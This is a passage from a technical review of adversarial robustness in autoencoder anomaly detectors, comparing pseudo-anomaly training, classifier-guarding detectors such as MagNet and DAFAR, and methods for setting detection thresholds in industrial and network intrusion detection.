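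The method raised AUROC by about two points on each of three sets of surveillance video (Ped2, Avenue and ShanghaiTech), in which people walking are normal and the anomalies include bicycles and running. On CIFAR-10, it raised AUROC from 60.1% to 67.8%. Ordinary Gaussian noise, with no generator, gained less than one point on each video set and reached 63.2% on CIFAR-10, so learning the noise helped on these datasets. It made little difference on KDD'99, where the share of anomalies caught rose from 95.1% to 96.3% with either kind of noise. (That test treats attacks as normal, because they are the majority in the dataset, and ordinary traffic as the anomaly.) The video figures are the best of five runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance.

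None of these tests includes an attacker trying to make anomalies, such as the cyclists in the videos, look normal. Bouman and Heskes also object that the experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from removing low-error regions far from the normal data.

### Hand-made anomalies in video

The same group's earlier methods had no inner search. Astrid, Zaheer and Lee (2021), in *Synthetic Temporal Anomaly Guided End-to-End Video Anomaly Detection*, made pseudo-anomalies by skipping frames, so that people in a 16-frame clip seemed to move two to five times as fast. Their network, STEAL Net, minimises the squared error on ordinary clips and maximises it on the fast ones. Its final layer keeps outputs between −1 and 1, which limits the error. Although only about 1% of training clips were pseudo-anomalies, the AUROC rose by 5.9 points on Ped2, 5.6 on Avenue and 2.4 on ShanghaiTech. *Self-Supervised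 Masked Convolutional Transformer Block for Anomaly Detection* (2022) warns that pseudo-anomalies lengthen training and can make it unstable if the two goals are unbalanced.

Astrid, Zaheer and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Not to Reconstruct Anomalies*, still skipped frames to speed up the input clips, but changed the target to the original clips at normal speed. Their second version pasted moving patches from unrelated photographs over the video. In the reconstructions, one model drew cyclists where they would have been at walking pace, and another replaced a backpack thrown into the air with empty background. *Video Anomaly Detection via Spatio-Temporal Pseudo-Anomaly Generation* (2023) uses the same target for two autoencoders, one trained on spatial pseudo-anomalies and the other on temporal ones.

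Each model's failures reflected how its training samples were made. The model trained on patches did poorly on a skateboarder whose board was almost invisible, since only the speed was unusual, while the one trained on skipped frames did poorly on someone pushing a stroller at walking pace. Both did poorly on a very thin bicycle.

### Returning the original or pushing the output away

These methods use two different training signals. If the network learns to return x when it receives x + d, the error on that input is

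err(x + d) = ||(x + d) − x|| = ||d||

An autoencoder that returns the original x when given the adversarial input x + d has a reconstruction error equal to the size of d. Training that pushes the output away from x + d doesn't tie the error to the size of d, because the output can land well beyond x or somewhere else. For a 784-pixel digit with pixel values from 0 to 1, each changed by at most 0.2, returning the original gives an error of at most 0.2 · √784 = 5.6. Pushing the output away could raise the error to 14 or more, because every pixel value is at least 0.5 away from black or white, whichever is farther.

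Training the autoencoder to return the original gives a smaller error, but it has two advantages. The loss has a minimum of zero, so training can't lower it without limit. The error also measures how far the input is from normal data, which is the distance an attacker has to cover. In the toy model, returning the original corresponds to k2 = 0, and pushing k2 below zero raised the error much more than it increased the distance the attacker had to move.

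Against ordinary anomalies, though, maximising the reconstruction error has done slightly better. In 2024, Astrid and colleagues collected their group's video results, including those of PseudoBound, another of the group's error-maximising methods. The table gives the AUROC in per cent. For unlearned noise with the original as the target, it shows the best of three noise levels on each dataset.

| Pseudo-anomaly | Training signal | Ped2 | Avenue | ShanghaiTech |
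|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 92.5 | 81.5 | 71.3 |
| Skipped frames | Push away | 98.4 | 87.1 | 73.7 |
| Skipped frames | Return the original | 96.5 | 84.7 | 76.0 |
| Patches | Push away | 95.3 | 85.4 | 72.8 |
| Patches | Return the original | 94.8 | 84.9 | 72.5 |
| Unlearned noise | Push away | 97.8 | 82.1 | 72.0 |
| Unlearned noise | Return the original | 93.3 | 82.1 | 71.9 |
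| Learned noise | Return the original | 94.6 | 83.2 | 73.2 |

Pushing away did better in eight of the nine comparisons, though in two of those the margin was a tenth of a point or less. It did clearly worse on ShanghaiTech with skipped frames. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of pushing away, because other settings differed too. With skipped frames, for example, pseudo-anomalies made up 1% of the training clips in one method and 20% in the other.

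Learned noise did worse than skipped frames on all three datasets, which is unsurprising because so many of the anomalies are people moving too fast. The advantage of learned noise is that it also works on data other than video.

### ARAE and the stability of the latent code

Salehi, Arya and colleagues (2020), in *ARAE*, also train the network to return the clean original, but their inner search looks for a different weakness. ARAE stands for adversarially robust autoencoder. For each normal input, projected gradient descent looks for the change that moves the latent code furthest:

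maximise ||E(x + d) − E(x)||², with no feature changed by more than ε

Calling the result d*, the outer step then minimises

||x − D(E(x + d*))||² + γ·||E(x + d*) − E(x)||²

The first term trains the decoder to output the clean original, and the second keeps the altered input's latent code close to the clean input's. Salehi and colleagues set γ to 0.1, and ε to 0.2 for MNIST and 0.05 for their other datasets.

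Salehi and colleagues expect a normal digit whose code has moved to reconstruct badly and cause a false alarm. This search does not look for inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs too well, so any benefit against anomalies is indirect. The encoder can reduce the second term by squeezing all inputs into a compact region of the latent space. The code of an anomaly then lands near normal codes, and the decoder produces something normal that doesn't match the input. In one example, a version of the network trained on 8s reconstructed a 1 as an 8. The first term stops the squeezing before it ruins the reconstruction of normal data.

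Bouman and Heskes doubt that this makes an autoencoder reliable, because anomalies built to be reconstructed well can have latent codes close to those of normal data.

When each MNIST digit was treated as the normal class in turn, ARAE had an average AUROC of 97.5%, compared with 95.9% for the same network trained with random noise. On two sets of brain scans, it reached 84.8% for haemorrhages and 97.0% for tumours, compared with 81.6% and 95.6% for the best competitor. On CIFAR-10, it scored slightly below two competitors, but that average excluded half of the classes because their scores were too close to chance.

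When the inner search targeted the reconstruction error instead of the latent code, the MNIST average was only 96.4%. Salehi and colleagues conclude that attacking the latent code is stronger, because the decoder can mask a disturbance in the code, and a search based only on the output can then miss it. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* reaches the opposite conclusion from tests on a plain autoencoder, whose MNIST AUROC was 77.3% under an attack on the latent code and 5.1% under an attack on the reconstruction error. The two results are compatible, because a search that is weak at fooling the detector can still help a model learn useful features.

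ARAE's own robustness test altered only the normal images, so it tested only for false alarms. With 8 as the normal digit, ARAE's AUROC was 86% when pixels could change by up to 0.05 and 76% when they could change by up to 0.1, while a competing detector's fell to 56% and 17%. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* altered both normal and anomalous images, with a limit of about 0.1, and used the same architecture for every detector it compared. ARAE's average AUROC on MNIST fell from 96.5% to 13.3%. This was better than the plain autoencoder's 5.1%, but the detector still usually rated normal digits as more anomalous than anomalies. Flatscher and colleagues later tried an ARAE-type loss on their water-network detector.

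### Why an altered anomaly can still get through

All of this training uses normal inputs with a perturbation added. An attacker instead starts from an anomaly and makes it look more normal, so the result may be far from the training samples.

Training on adversarial samples near the normal data can leave the detector blind to anomalies further out, as a variant of the toy model shows. Suppose the decoder removes up to 1 unit of any departure from the first axis and copies the rest. It turns (1, 0.7, 0) into (1, 0, 0), an error of 0.7, which is what the return-the-original target requires. An inner search with a budget of 1 therefore finds no failures. But the decoder turns (0, 3, 0) into (0, 2, 0), an error of 1, which is not above the threshold. The detector misses every anomaly on the second axis, even without an attack. Pushing the output away doesn't fix this, because training could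 raise the error near the normal data by any amount and still leave it low further out.

The problem may be milder in practice, because real networks generalise beyond their training samples, but one experiment suggests it could also be worse. In *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, an autoencoder trained on altered normal digits had an AUROC of 74.5% when the attacker altered normal digits, against 16.7% for an undefended one. When the attacker altered only the anomalies, the defended autoencoder did worse than the undefended one, with 75.3% against 93.9%. It also did worse under this attack on Fashion-MNIST, with 67.7% against 78.8%, while the two scores were almost equal on CIFAR-10. The paper attributes the worse results to overfitting to altered normal data.

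That result applies only partly to ARAE and the learned noise. The defence in that experiment lowers the error between the output and the *altered* input, so the network learns to reproduce small perturbations, which helps an attacker evade detection. Training towards the clean original should discourage this. However, a detector in use can only compare its output with the input it received, because the defender has the clean original only for samples it altered itself.

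A defender with a few real anomalies could start the inner search from those instead, which would make the training samples more like an actual attack. The defender would then again have to ask how well training on known anomalies carries over to new ones.

### Learned masks and blended noise

Jewell, Khazaie and Mohsenzadeh (2021), in *One-Class Learned Encoder-Decoder Network with Adversarial Context Masking for Novelty Detection*, hide parts of the image instead of adding noise. In their method, OLED, a second network chooses which pixels to blank out to maximise the reconstruction error, and the autoencoder learns to fill them in. The mask always covers the same share of the image, 12.5% in their experiments, which keeps the errors comparable between images. The mask network is also used at test time. On MNIST, OLED had an AUROC of 98.5%, against 89.4% for an autoencoder with a randomly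 placed square mask of about the same area. Without masks at test time, the scores were 97.7% and 92.1% respectively. Jewell and colleagues used 150 labelled outliers to help choose the best point in training, which a defender without anomalies could not do.

Barker, Bhowmik and colleagues, in *Robust Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection via Adversarially Learned Continuous Noise Corruption*, return to noise with a method called ALCN. Their generator turns 256 random numbers into a full noise image n without seeing the input. They blend the two:

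α·x + (1 − α)·n

The weight α changes at random between 0.2 and 0.9 at every step to stop the generator from settling on noise that erases the image. The average AUROC was 89% with nine MNIST digits as normal and the tenth as the anomaly, compared with 70% for the same kind of autoencoder trained on Gaussian noise.

Both methods maximise the error against the clean original. This overlaps with the goal of the 2024 generator, because an autoencoder that copies the noise into its output has a low error against the noisy input and a high error against the clean image. But a corruption can also raise the error against the clean image by making the output wrong in any other way, which doesn't help an evader.

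### What the search fixes in advance

An inner search finds only changes that its designer has allowed. The main choices in the four methods are these:

| | Learned noise (2024) | ARAE | OLED | ALCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Normal input | Normal input | Normal input | Normal input |
| What the search looks for | Large noise that the autoencoder reproduces | Largest move in the latent code | Largest error against the original | Largest error against the original |
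| What may change | Any feature | Any feature | 12.5% of pixels, blanked | The whole image |
| Limit on the change | Valid pixel range, for video and photographs | 0.2 or 0.05 per feature | Fixed share of pixels | Noise has 10% to 80% of the weight |
| Search method | Second network | Projected gradient descent | Second network | Second network |

The choice of norm matters as much as the budget. A limit of 0.05 on every feature excludes the attack of Erba and colleagues, who rewrote the readings of only four sensors. Salehi and colleagues tried a search that also covered small rotations, small shifts and changes limited in the L2 norm. It raised the AUROC for the digit 8 from 92.4% to 95.6% but left the average over all ten digits unchanged.

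A search by projected gradient descent also needs a step size and a number of steps. If each step moves a pixel by 0.01, ten steps can't move it by more than 0.1, even if the budget is 0.2. When *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* varied these settings in attacks on trained detectors, extra steps had little effect, but a larger budget had a large one. Setting the budget too low is therefore a bigger risk for a defender than stopping the search early. Setting it too high is also a problem, because x + d may then be a valid normal input that the network learns to reconstruct incorrectly. Salehi and colleagues advise tuning the budget ε to the diversity of the normal data when that data includes several classes.

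The search also slows training. Each step of projected gradient descent needs a forward and a backward pass, so ten steps through the full autoencoder make training take about eleven times as long. ARAE's search passes only through the encoder, roughly half of the network, which lowers the figure to about six. Barker and colleagues attribute ARAE's slow training to this search. A generator replaces the steps with one pass through a second network, but it searches less thoroughly because it doesn't refine the change for each input.

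At test time, ARAE and the learned-noise method need no more computation than a plain autoencoder, while OLED has to run its mask network on every input. When Astrid and colleagues kept their noise generator at test time, the AUROC on Ped2 fell from 94.6% to about 91%, below the score of an autoencoder trained on normal data alone.

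## Amplifying the error when the autoencoder guards a classifier

An input altered just enough to fool a classifier stays close to the normal data, which leaves an ordinary autoencoder little to detect. For example, changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.005 moves the image a distance of only 0.005 · √784 = 0.14. An autoencoder that gets each pixel of a clean digit wrong by 0.01 makes an error twice that size.

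*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) started this line of work. It rejects inputs with high reconstruction error, passes the rest through another autoencoder, and classifies the reconstructions. On MNIST, it rejected or correctly classified over 99% of adversarial images from nine of ten attacks, and 92% from the tenth. On the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, the results ranged from 76% to 100%, and smaller perturbations were harder to handle. One attack got past the defence 17% of the time with an L2 budget of 0.5 and 24% with a budget of 0.25, although the smaller change fooled the unprotected classifier less often.

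Meng and Chen concluded that reconstruction error works poorly when it is small, so for CIFAR-10 they also compared the classifier's outputs on the input and on its reconstruction. Later defences use the classifier more to enlarge the signal. Most still train only on normal data, so they rely on the detector's design rather than error-maximising training to raise the error on adversarial inputs.

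### Why the classifier's features help

A small example shows where the amplification comes from. Suppose normal inputs have the form (x1, 0), and a classifier computes one feature, z = x1 + 10·x2. It chooses class A if z is positive and class B otherwise. Since x2 is always zero in normal data, nothing in training reduces its large weight.

The attacker changes (1, 0) to (1, −0.2), which lowers z from 1 to −1 and flips the label. An autoencoder that has learned to erase x2 reconstructs the altered input as (1, 0), so the reconstruction error is only 0.2, the size of the perturbation.

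Now suppose the decoder receives the classifier's feature z and outputs (z, 0). It still reconstructs every normal input perfectly, but it turns the altered input into (−1, 0). The error is √(2² + 0.2²), or about 2.01, ten times the perturbation. The attacker has to change z to change the label, which also increases the reconstruction error.

The amplification helps less when the original input is close to the boundary between classes. Changing (0.05, 0) to (0.05, −0.01) also flips the label, but the error is only about 0.1. In a real detector, some normal inputs would have larger errors than that.

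### DAFAR

In *DAFAR*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2021) built a detector on this principle. They attach a decoder to the layers that extract the classifier's features, so those layers also serve as the encoder of an autoencoder. They train the network on normal images only, minimising the sum of the reconstruction error and the usual classification loss. They call the decoder a plug-in that leaves the classifier unmodified, but this joint training does change the classifier's weights. Accuracy did not fall, and was about 99% on MNIST and 86% on CIFAR-10.

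Liu and colleagues perturbed 1,000 MNIST images to check that attacks disturb the features more than random noise does. Random noise moved the features by an average distance of 36, while FGSM and PGD perturbations of the same nominal strength moved them by 103 and 96. That strength was 0.3, nearly a third of the way from black to white, so the measurement supports the mechanism for strong attacks but provides little evidence about subtle ones.

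Stronger attacks produced larger reconstruction errors, but no fixed threshold perfectly separated adversarial images from clean ones, especially when the attack was weak. On CIFAR-10, the errors from weak attacks overlapped noticeably with those from clean images.

Liu and colleagues responded by training a second autoencoder, C, on the differences between normal images and their reconstructions. If r = x − D(E(x)) is that difference image, the anomaly score is

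||r − C(r)||

A plain reconstruction error measures only the size of r. The second autoencoder's score can also depend on the pattern of r, because this autoencoder has learned the decoder's ordinary mistakes. An adversarial image whose r is no larger than normal may still score high if the mistakes are in unusual places. Training C requires no adversarial samples.

The threshold is calculated from the scores of normal training images. The paper's formula sets it at the mean plus two or three times σ/n, where σ is the standard deviation and n is the number of images. With tens of thousands of images, that threshold would be almost exactly the mean and would flag about half of all normal inputs, so the division by n looks like a misprint. A threshold three standard deviations above the mean would flag about 0.13% of normally distributed scores, which is close to the 0.16% false alarm rate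 reported for MNIST.

At that rate, the system detected every FGSM image on MNIST, at every strength tested. On CIFAR-10, with a false alarm rate of 3.49%, it detected every FGSM image at most strengths but missed some of the weakest. Liu and colleagues also tested PGD, Carlini–Wagner (which searches for a small change that still produces the wrong label) and JSMA (which alters a few influential pixels). They reported results about as consistent across these attacks as MagNet's. The attacker in these experiments knew the classifier but not the defence.

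These rates are for the full system, so they don't show how well the first decoder works without the second autoencoder. When an attack is too weak to detect, the system falls back on classifying the reconstruction, as MagNet does, because reconstruction may remove the perturbation.

### Matching predictions instead of pixels

Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, argue against training the autoencoder on pixel error. An autoencoder that learns to copy its input accurately may copy the perturbation too. In the two-number example, it might reconstruct (1, −0.2) as (1, −0.19). The pixel error is then only 0.01, and the classifier chooses the wrong class both before and after reconstruction.

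They keep the classifier M fixed and train the autoencoder AE to preserve its output probabilities. The loss, averaged over normal inputs, is

KL( M(x) || M(AE(x)) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence for two lists of class probabilities p and q is the sum of p·log(p/q) over the classes. It is zero when the lists are identical and large when a class is likely under p but very unlikely under q. Training the autoencoder needs neither adversarial samples nor class labels, because the classifier's own output is the target.

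At test time, the same divergence is the anomaly score. Suppose the classifier in the example gives class A the probability 1/(1 + exp(−4z)). For the adversarial input (1, −0.2), that probability is 1.8%. The score is about 3.9 if the autoencoder returns (1, 0), which raises the probability to 98.2%, but about 0.002 if it returns (1, −0.19).

The score doesn't compare pixels, so it is not a reconstruction error in the usual sense. For example, the autoencoder could reconstruct the normal input (1, 0) as (0, 0.1), which has the same z. The score would then be zero, even though the reconstruction is about 1 away from the input. Similarly, reconstructions of real photographs looked like noise but often led the classifier to the correct label. When the score exceeds the threshold, the system flags the input and uses the label of the reconstruction.

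This kind of score measures whether reconstruction changes the classifier's decision, not how unusual the input is. Vacanti and Van Looveren applied blur, noise and other common damage to CIFAR-10 images. The average score was roughly three to six times as high when the damage changed a correct label to a wrong one as when the label stayed the same. The score is therefore useful for protecting a classifier, but it can't replace an anomaly detector in a system that has no classifier.

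When the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence, the AUROC against the Carlini–Wagner attack was 99.9% on MNIST, about 98% on Fashion-MNIST and 93.0% on CIFAR-10. Against SLIDE, which changes only the most influential pixels at each step, the AUROC was 88.8% on CIFAR-10.

The new loss also beat the ordinary squared error at restoring the correct label. After a Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, accuracy was 99.3% with the new loss and 98.9% with squared error. On CIFAR-10, with the stronger of two classifiers, it was 80.5% and 16.5%. The paper attributes the difference to perturbations that an autoencoder trained on pixels leaves in place, but the autoencoder more likely lost detail that this classifier needed when it compressed each photograph into 40 numbers. If the perturbations had survived, accuracy should have been closer to zero, because the unprotected classifier was almost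 always wrong. Instead, the pixel-trained version scored between 16% and 17% against every attack, including FGSM at three strengths. The experiment shows that the new loss preserves such detail better, but it doesn't compare how well the two versions detect attacks.

On CIFAR-10, *Nowhere to Hide* later used the same divergence between predictions as part of a detector that rejects an image when a pair of measurements is an outlier.

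### One autoencoder per layer

DAFAR uses the classifier's features to reconstruct the input. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* instead keeps the classifier fixed and trains a separate autoencoder to reconstruct the values of each of several hidden layers. The argument for looking deeper is that each layer can stretch distances. Ten layers that each stretch a change by a factor of 1.5 make it about 58 times as large. A network won't necessarily stretch every perturbation this way.

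The experiments were mostly consistent with this. Images altered by FGSM already stood out in the early layers, while those altered by more careful attacks, such as Carlini–Wagner, stood out only in layers near the end.

Each autoencoder supplies a reconstruction error and the length of its latent code, and a final detector combines these measurements from all the layers. If the defender knows which attack to expect, the study uses a support vector machine, a standard classifier, trained on labelled normal and adversarial samples. Otherwise there are no adversarial samples to label, so the study uses an Isolation Forest, which learns from normal data and flags points that a few random splits can separate from the rest.

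The researchers also trained the support vector machine only on FGSM samples and tested it on other attacks. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for two of their six combinations of network and dataset. SVHN is a dataset of house number photographs. BIM repeats FGSM in small steps, and DeepFool searches for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary.

| Network and data | Final detector trained on | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
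|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | The attack used in the test | 100.0 | 100.0 | 91.4 | 97.8 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | FGSM only | 100.0 | 95.3 | 84.6 | 92.4 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | Normal data only | 78.4 | 97.5 | 65.3 | 68.2 |
| ResNet, SVHN | The attack used in the test | 99.8 | 99.1 | 95.5 | 97.3 |
| ResNet, SVHN | FGSM only | 99.8 | 92.5 | 75.7 | 87.0 |
| ResNet, SVHN | Normal data only | 98.9 | 95.5 | 89.4 | 90.0 |

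Against Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-10, the supervised version, which was trained on the attack, scored almost 30 points higher than the Isolation Forest. It also used the full latent codes, which the Isolation Forest did not, but this explains little of the gap, because the supervised version still reached 94.3% with only the two measurements per layer.

Training on a different attack from the one tested was less reliable. Across all six combinations, training on FGSM did better than training on normal data in 12 of 18 tests on other attacks. It did worse in the other six, including all three on SVHN with ResNet. Error-maximising training with labelled anomalies had similarly mixed results on new kinds of anomaly.

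*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) refines the idea that perturbations grow from layer to layer. Across 12 combinations of network and dataset, at least one step between layers amplified the change beyond the range measured for harmless changes, such as cropping or flipping, in 88% of attacked images, compared with 4% for the harmless changes themselves. On average, the largest jump accounted for 70% of the total amplification, so the growth is concentrated in a few places.

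One detector uses small networks, trained on normal images, to reconstruct the classifier's earlier hidden layers from the last one. Its score is highest when the reconstruction errors are large and confined to a few layers. On CIFAR-10, this score alone had an AUROC of 99.9% against FGSM and 96.9% against PGD, but only 85.4% against Square Attack, which uses random search instead of gradients. A second score, based on how much the classifier's output changes when the image is slightly transformed, reached 97.5% against Square Attack. The detector that combines both scores was much weaker against an attacker who knew how it worked.

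*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) also works on a classifier's intermediate features. Normal and adversarial features overlap heavily in their raw form, but an autoencoder's reconstruction error and the shift in its latent code separate them better. The attacker creates the adversarial features with an autoencoder too, which may be one reason this defence suits the attack.

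### Reconstructing an explanation

Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, brought the approach to network traffic from internet-connected household and industrial devices. Their autoencoder reconstructs neither the traffic nor the classifier's features. It reconstructs SHAP values, which divide a classifier's output among the input features:

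f(x) ≈ φ0 + φ1 + … + φM

Here φ0 is the average output over a set of background samples, and each other term is the contribution of one feature. A sample with 39 traffic features therefore becomes a list of 39 contributions. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct these lists for unaltered traffic, and the system flags a sample as adversarial if the error on its list is too high.

A small perturbation can greatly change the explanation. The time between packets ranked 33rd in importance out of the 39 features in unaltered traffic, but second after an FGSM attack.

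The attacks were FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, all computed against the intrusion classifier with full knowledge of it. The detection threshold was a reconstruction error of 0.02, the 99th percentile on clean validation data. The detector wrongly flagged 45 of 10,000 clean test samples. Of 10,000 adversarial samples per attack, it missed 52 from FGSM, none from PGD and 96 from DeepFool.

An adversarially trained autoencoder did far worse, with 265 false alarms and 790 to 3,351 misses. This comparison is hard to interpret because the paper describes that baseline in one place as trained on FGSM samples and in another as trained only on clean data.

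The paper's table also gives identical SHAP values for FGSM and DeepFool on every feature, which two different attacks should not produce. Either the table contains a copying error or the two sets of samples overlap more than the separate results suggest. The paper gives no perturbation budget, so the results don't establish whether the method detects the weak attacks that caused trouble for DAFAR. The attacks also change the feature values directly, and when Bunzel and Siwakoti turned their altered timings back into real packets, most of the effect disappeared.

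According to the paper's equations, the autoencoder trains only on the SHAP values of "clean" traffic, which here means malicious traffic that no attacker has disguised. If the clean test samples were also undisguised malicious traffic, the 45 false alarms don't measure how often the detector would flag harmless traffic, which makes up most of the traffic on an ordinary network.

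## How the threshold is set and what it assumes about the attack

Researchers recommending other defences often object that defences trained on bad samples work only if the defender already knows what the attack looks like. D'Angelo, Ficco and Palmieri (2026), in *Inter-layer autoencoder for mitigating evasion attacks against network intrusion detection systems*, say that one advantage of their defence is that it needs no prior knowledge of the specific attack. Meng and Chen complained in 2017 that earlier defences either targeted specific attacks or didn't work.

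*Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) reaches the same view after trying to build such defences for two water testbeds. The researchers found it hard to design a defence without information about the adversarial samples, and neural networks trained on those samples didn't generalise to other systems and attack scenarios. Erba and colleagues argue that adversarial training doesn't apply to industrial detectors at all, because the defender has no attack samples. That is too strong, since a defender can alter normal data instead, as ARAE does, although the altered data may not look much like a disguised attack.

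Whether the objection holds depends on where the defender uses knowledge of the attack. It can inform the choice of training samples, the features the detector monitors, the threshold, or other settings such as the weight λ. Many detectors avoid using it for one of these choices but rely on it for another.

### Training samples and features

Training an autoencoder to maximise its error on recorded attacks depends on those recordings, which are scarce. According to *Detecting and Localizing Cyber-Physical Attacks in Water Distribution Systems*, most methods for water networks rely on labelled attack records that operators rarely have.

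In *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary classifiers on traffic from a miniature gas pipeline to find out how many records a detector might need. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) caught 98.7% of the malicious packets when trained with 48,049 attack samples, but only about 44% with 5,000. Three examples were enough to detect an attack that used a command absent from normal traffic, but detection of falsified sensor readings kept improving as long as the researchers added samples. They suspect the classifiers were mostly memorising particular attacks.

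An autoencoder starts from normal data, so error-maximising training probably needs far fewer samples. Angiulli and colleagues got large gains from 100 anomalies or fewer. *Comparison of industrial control system anomaly detection methods* (2024) also found that large numbers of attack examples were unnecessary. In its simulation of an autoclave, a pressurised oven used in manufacturing, simple methods did very well, but fluctuating environmental conditions caused significant problems.

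Training a detector on attack samples can also make it less accurate if the samples lie very close to normal data. Meng and Chen describe an earlier detector that flagged many normal inputs after training on slightly perturbed ones.

A defender can build knowledge of the attack into a detector without training it on attack data. For example, a defender who knows that intruders disguise their traffic by changing the time between packets could reasonably train an autoencoder only on normal timings. That autoencoder would not detect an intruder who changed packet lengths instead.

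More broadly, the threshold assumes that the attack moves the input far enough from normal data. In *On and off the manifold*, Al-Fawa'reh, Abu-khalaf and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier research for concentrating on "off-manifold" attacks, which leave the region where normal data lie, and overlooking subtler ones that stay inside it. If the autoencoder reconstructs that whole region well, no threshold on its error will catch an attack there without also flagging normal data.

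### Thresholds from normal data alone

In benign calibration, the defender runs the trained autoencoder on normal data and sets the threshold τ so that a chosen share of the reconstruction errors, say 99%, lies below it. About 1% of future normal inputs should then raise an alarm, provided they resemble the calibration data.

Normal data determine the false alarm rate. The detection rate depends on the errors of an attack that the defender may never have seen.

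The industrial detector that Erba and colleagues attacked follows *Deep-Learning Approach to the Detection and Localization of Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2018), which introduced an autoencoder for water distribution systems. It sets τ at the 99.5th percentile of the average errors on the training data. To reduce false alarms further, it averages the error over a window of recent readings and raises an alarm only if that average exceeds τ. Its false alarm rate was about 1% on both BATADAL, a simulated water network, and WADI, a physical testbed, and it caught 60% of the attack readings on BATADAL and 68% on WADI. The four-sensor attack described earlier cut the detection rate on WADI to 12% without any change to the threshold or the normal data.

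The same false alarm rate can mean very different workloads for operators. BATADAL has a reading every 15 minutes, so a 1% rate flags about one normal reading a day. WADI has a reading every second, so the same rate flags 864 a day. False alarms tend to come in runs, so operators would see fewer separate alerts than flagged readings.

The percentile is a matter of judgement. *A Joint Reconstruction-Triplet Loss Autoencoder Approach Towards Unseen Attack Detection* (2025), which deals with connected vehicles, uses the 99th and compares values from the 90th to the 100th. At the 100th percentile, τ equals the largest normal error in the calibration data, so a single outlier determines it. For power grids, *Training Strategies for Autoencoder-based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) suggests plotting the share of normal errors below each value and placing τ where the curve flattens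 out after its steep rise. Applying this rule requires only normal errors, but the researchers arrived at it after trying thresholds against one attack, which lowered the reported flow on a single power line by 10%.

Meng and Chen choose the highest false alarm rate they will accept, then find a threshold that meets it on normal validation data, which amounts to choosing a percentile. They describe this as the highest such threshold but must mean the lowest, because raising a threshold can only reduce false alarms. Liu and colleagues also set DAFAR's threshold using only scores on normal data.

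The false alarm rate in use can differ from the one the defender chose. A network usually reconstructs its own training data better than new data, so a threshold set at a percentile of the training errors tends to be too low. Normal data held back from training give a better estimate. High percentiles also need plenty of data, because only five of 1,000 normal samples lie above the 99.5th. Error-maximising training can also change the errors on normal data, so the defender has to set the threshold after that training. In the photograph experiments of Yamaç and colleagues, these errors became roughly ten times as large.

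*IDSForge* (2026) warns that detectors which compare a single score with a threshold become outdated as normal traffic changes. *DAICS* (2020), a detector for industrial plants, recalculates its threshold from recent errors to keep up with changing noise. That should help with noisy sensors, but an intruder who raised the errors slowly enough might also raise the threshold.

An attacker can also target the false alarm rate. Ahsan and Liu (2026), in *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, used a compromised device to send valid, harmless messages crafted to look like an attack. Between 80% and 100% of the messages set off false alarms, depending on the detector. They estimated that the extra alerts would lengthen a security team's delay in investigating genuine ones from about 9.5 to 11.4 hours in a single day. Retraining the detectors on the crafted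 messages stopped the false alarms but sharply reduced detection of several kinds of real attack. These detectors were classifiers, not autoencoders, but a threshold set at a percentile of the reconstruction errors on ordinary traffic offers no protection against harmless traffic designed to exceed it.

### Thresholds tuned on labelled attacks

Other researchers train on normal data but use labelled attacks to set the threshold. They usually look for the highest F1 score:

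F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, and recall is the detection rate. Another rule chooses the threshold that maximises the Youden index, the detection rate minus the false alarm rate.

Ogunsusi (2023), in *From Patterns to Threats*, trained an autoencoder on 1.13 million normal records from a testbed of connected devices, then set the threshold using a validation set that included about 90,500 attack records. On the test data, the detector caught 73% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1.1%. The test records were not used to set the threshold, but they came from the same dataset as the validation records and covered the same fourteen kinds of attack. The results therefore don't show how well the threshold would work on a new kind of attack.

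Precision was 96% on that data, but attacks made up 27% of it, far more than on most working networks. If only one record in a thousand were an attack, the same detector's precision would be about 6%, and a different threshold would maximise F1.

Choosing the threshold by F1 can produce a useless detector. If 80% of the validation samples are attacks, flagging everything gives a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.89. *Spectral Geometry and Bosonic-Bloch Probes* (2026), which compares a classical and a quantum autoencoder, reports that thresholds tuned for F1 produced degenerate classifiers. It instead sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of errors on normal validation samples.

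Computing the Youden index requires examples of attacks, although the index doesn't change with their proportion in the data. *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026) uses it to set thresholds for detectors in electrical substations, then advises operators to recalibrate on their own normal traffic. They can't compute the index from normal traffic alone, so they would have to get attack data from elsewhere or switch to a percentile threshold.

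Some studies tune the threshold on their test data. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Process-Complex Industrial Time Series* (2026) does this with 46 runs of an industrial process, 22 of them anomalous. It states that the results estimate the best achievable performance and that the thresholds are not meant for deployment. According to *DAICS*, earlier industrial detectors also had thresholds tuned at test time, which works in the laboratory but not on a running plant whose noise levels change.

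A detector described as learning only from normal data may still have a threshold that was set using attacks. One example is the detector in *TRACE* (Johns, 2026), although it isn't an autoencoder. It converts graphs of system activity into points and scores a new graph by its distance from benign ones. Johns trains it on benign graphs alone but sets the threshold on a validation set that includes labelled attacks, so she applies the term "benign-only" just to the learning stage. For defenders without labelled attacks, she suggests setting the threshold at a percentile of benign scores, which she did not test.

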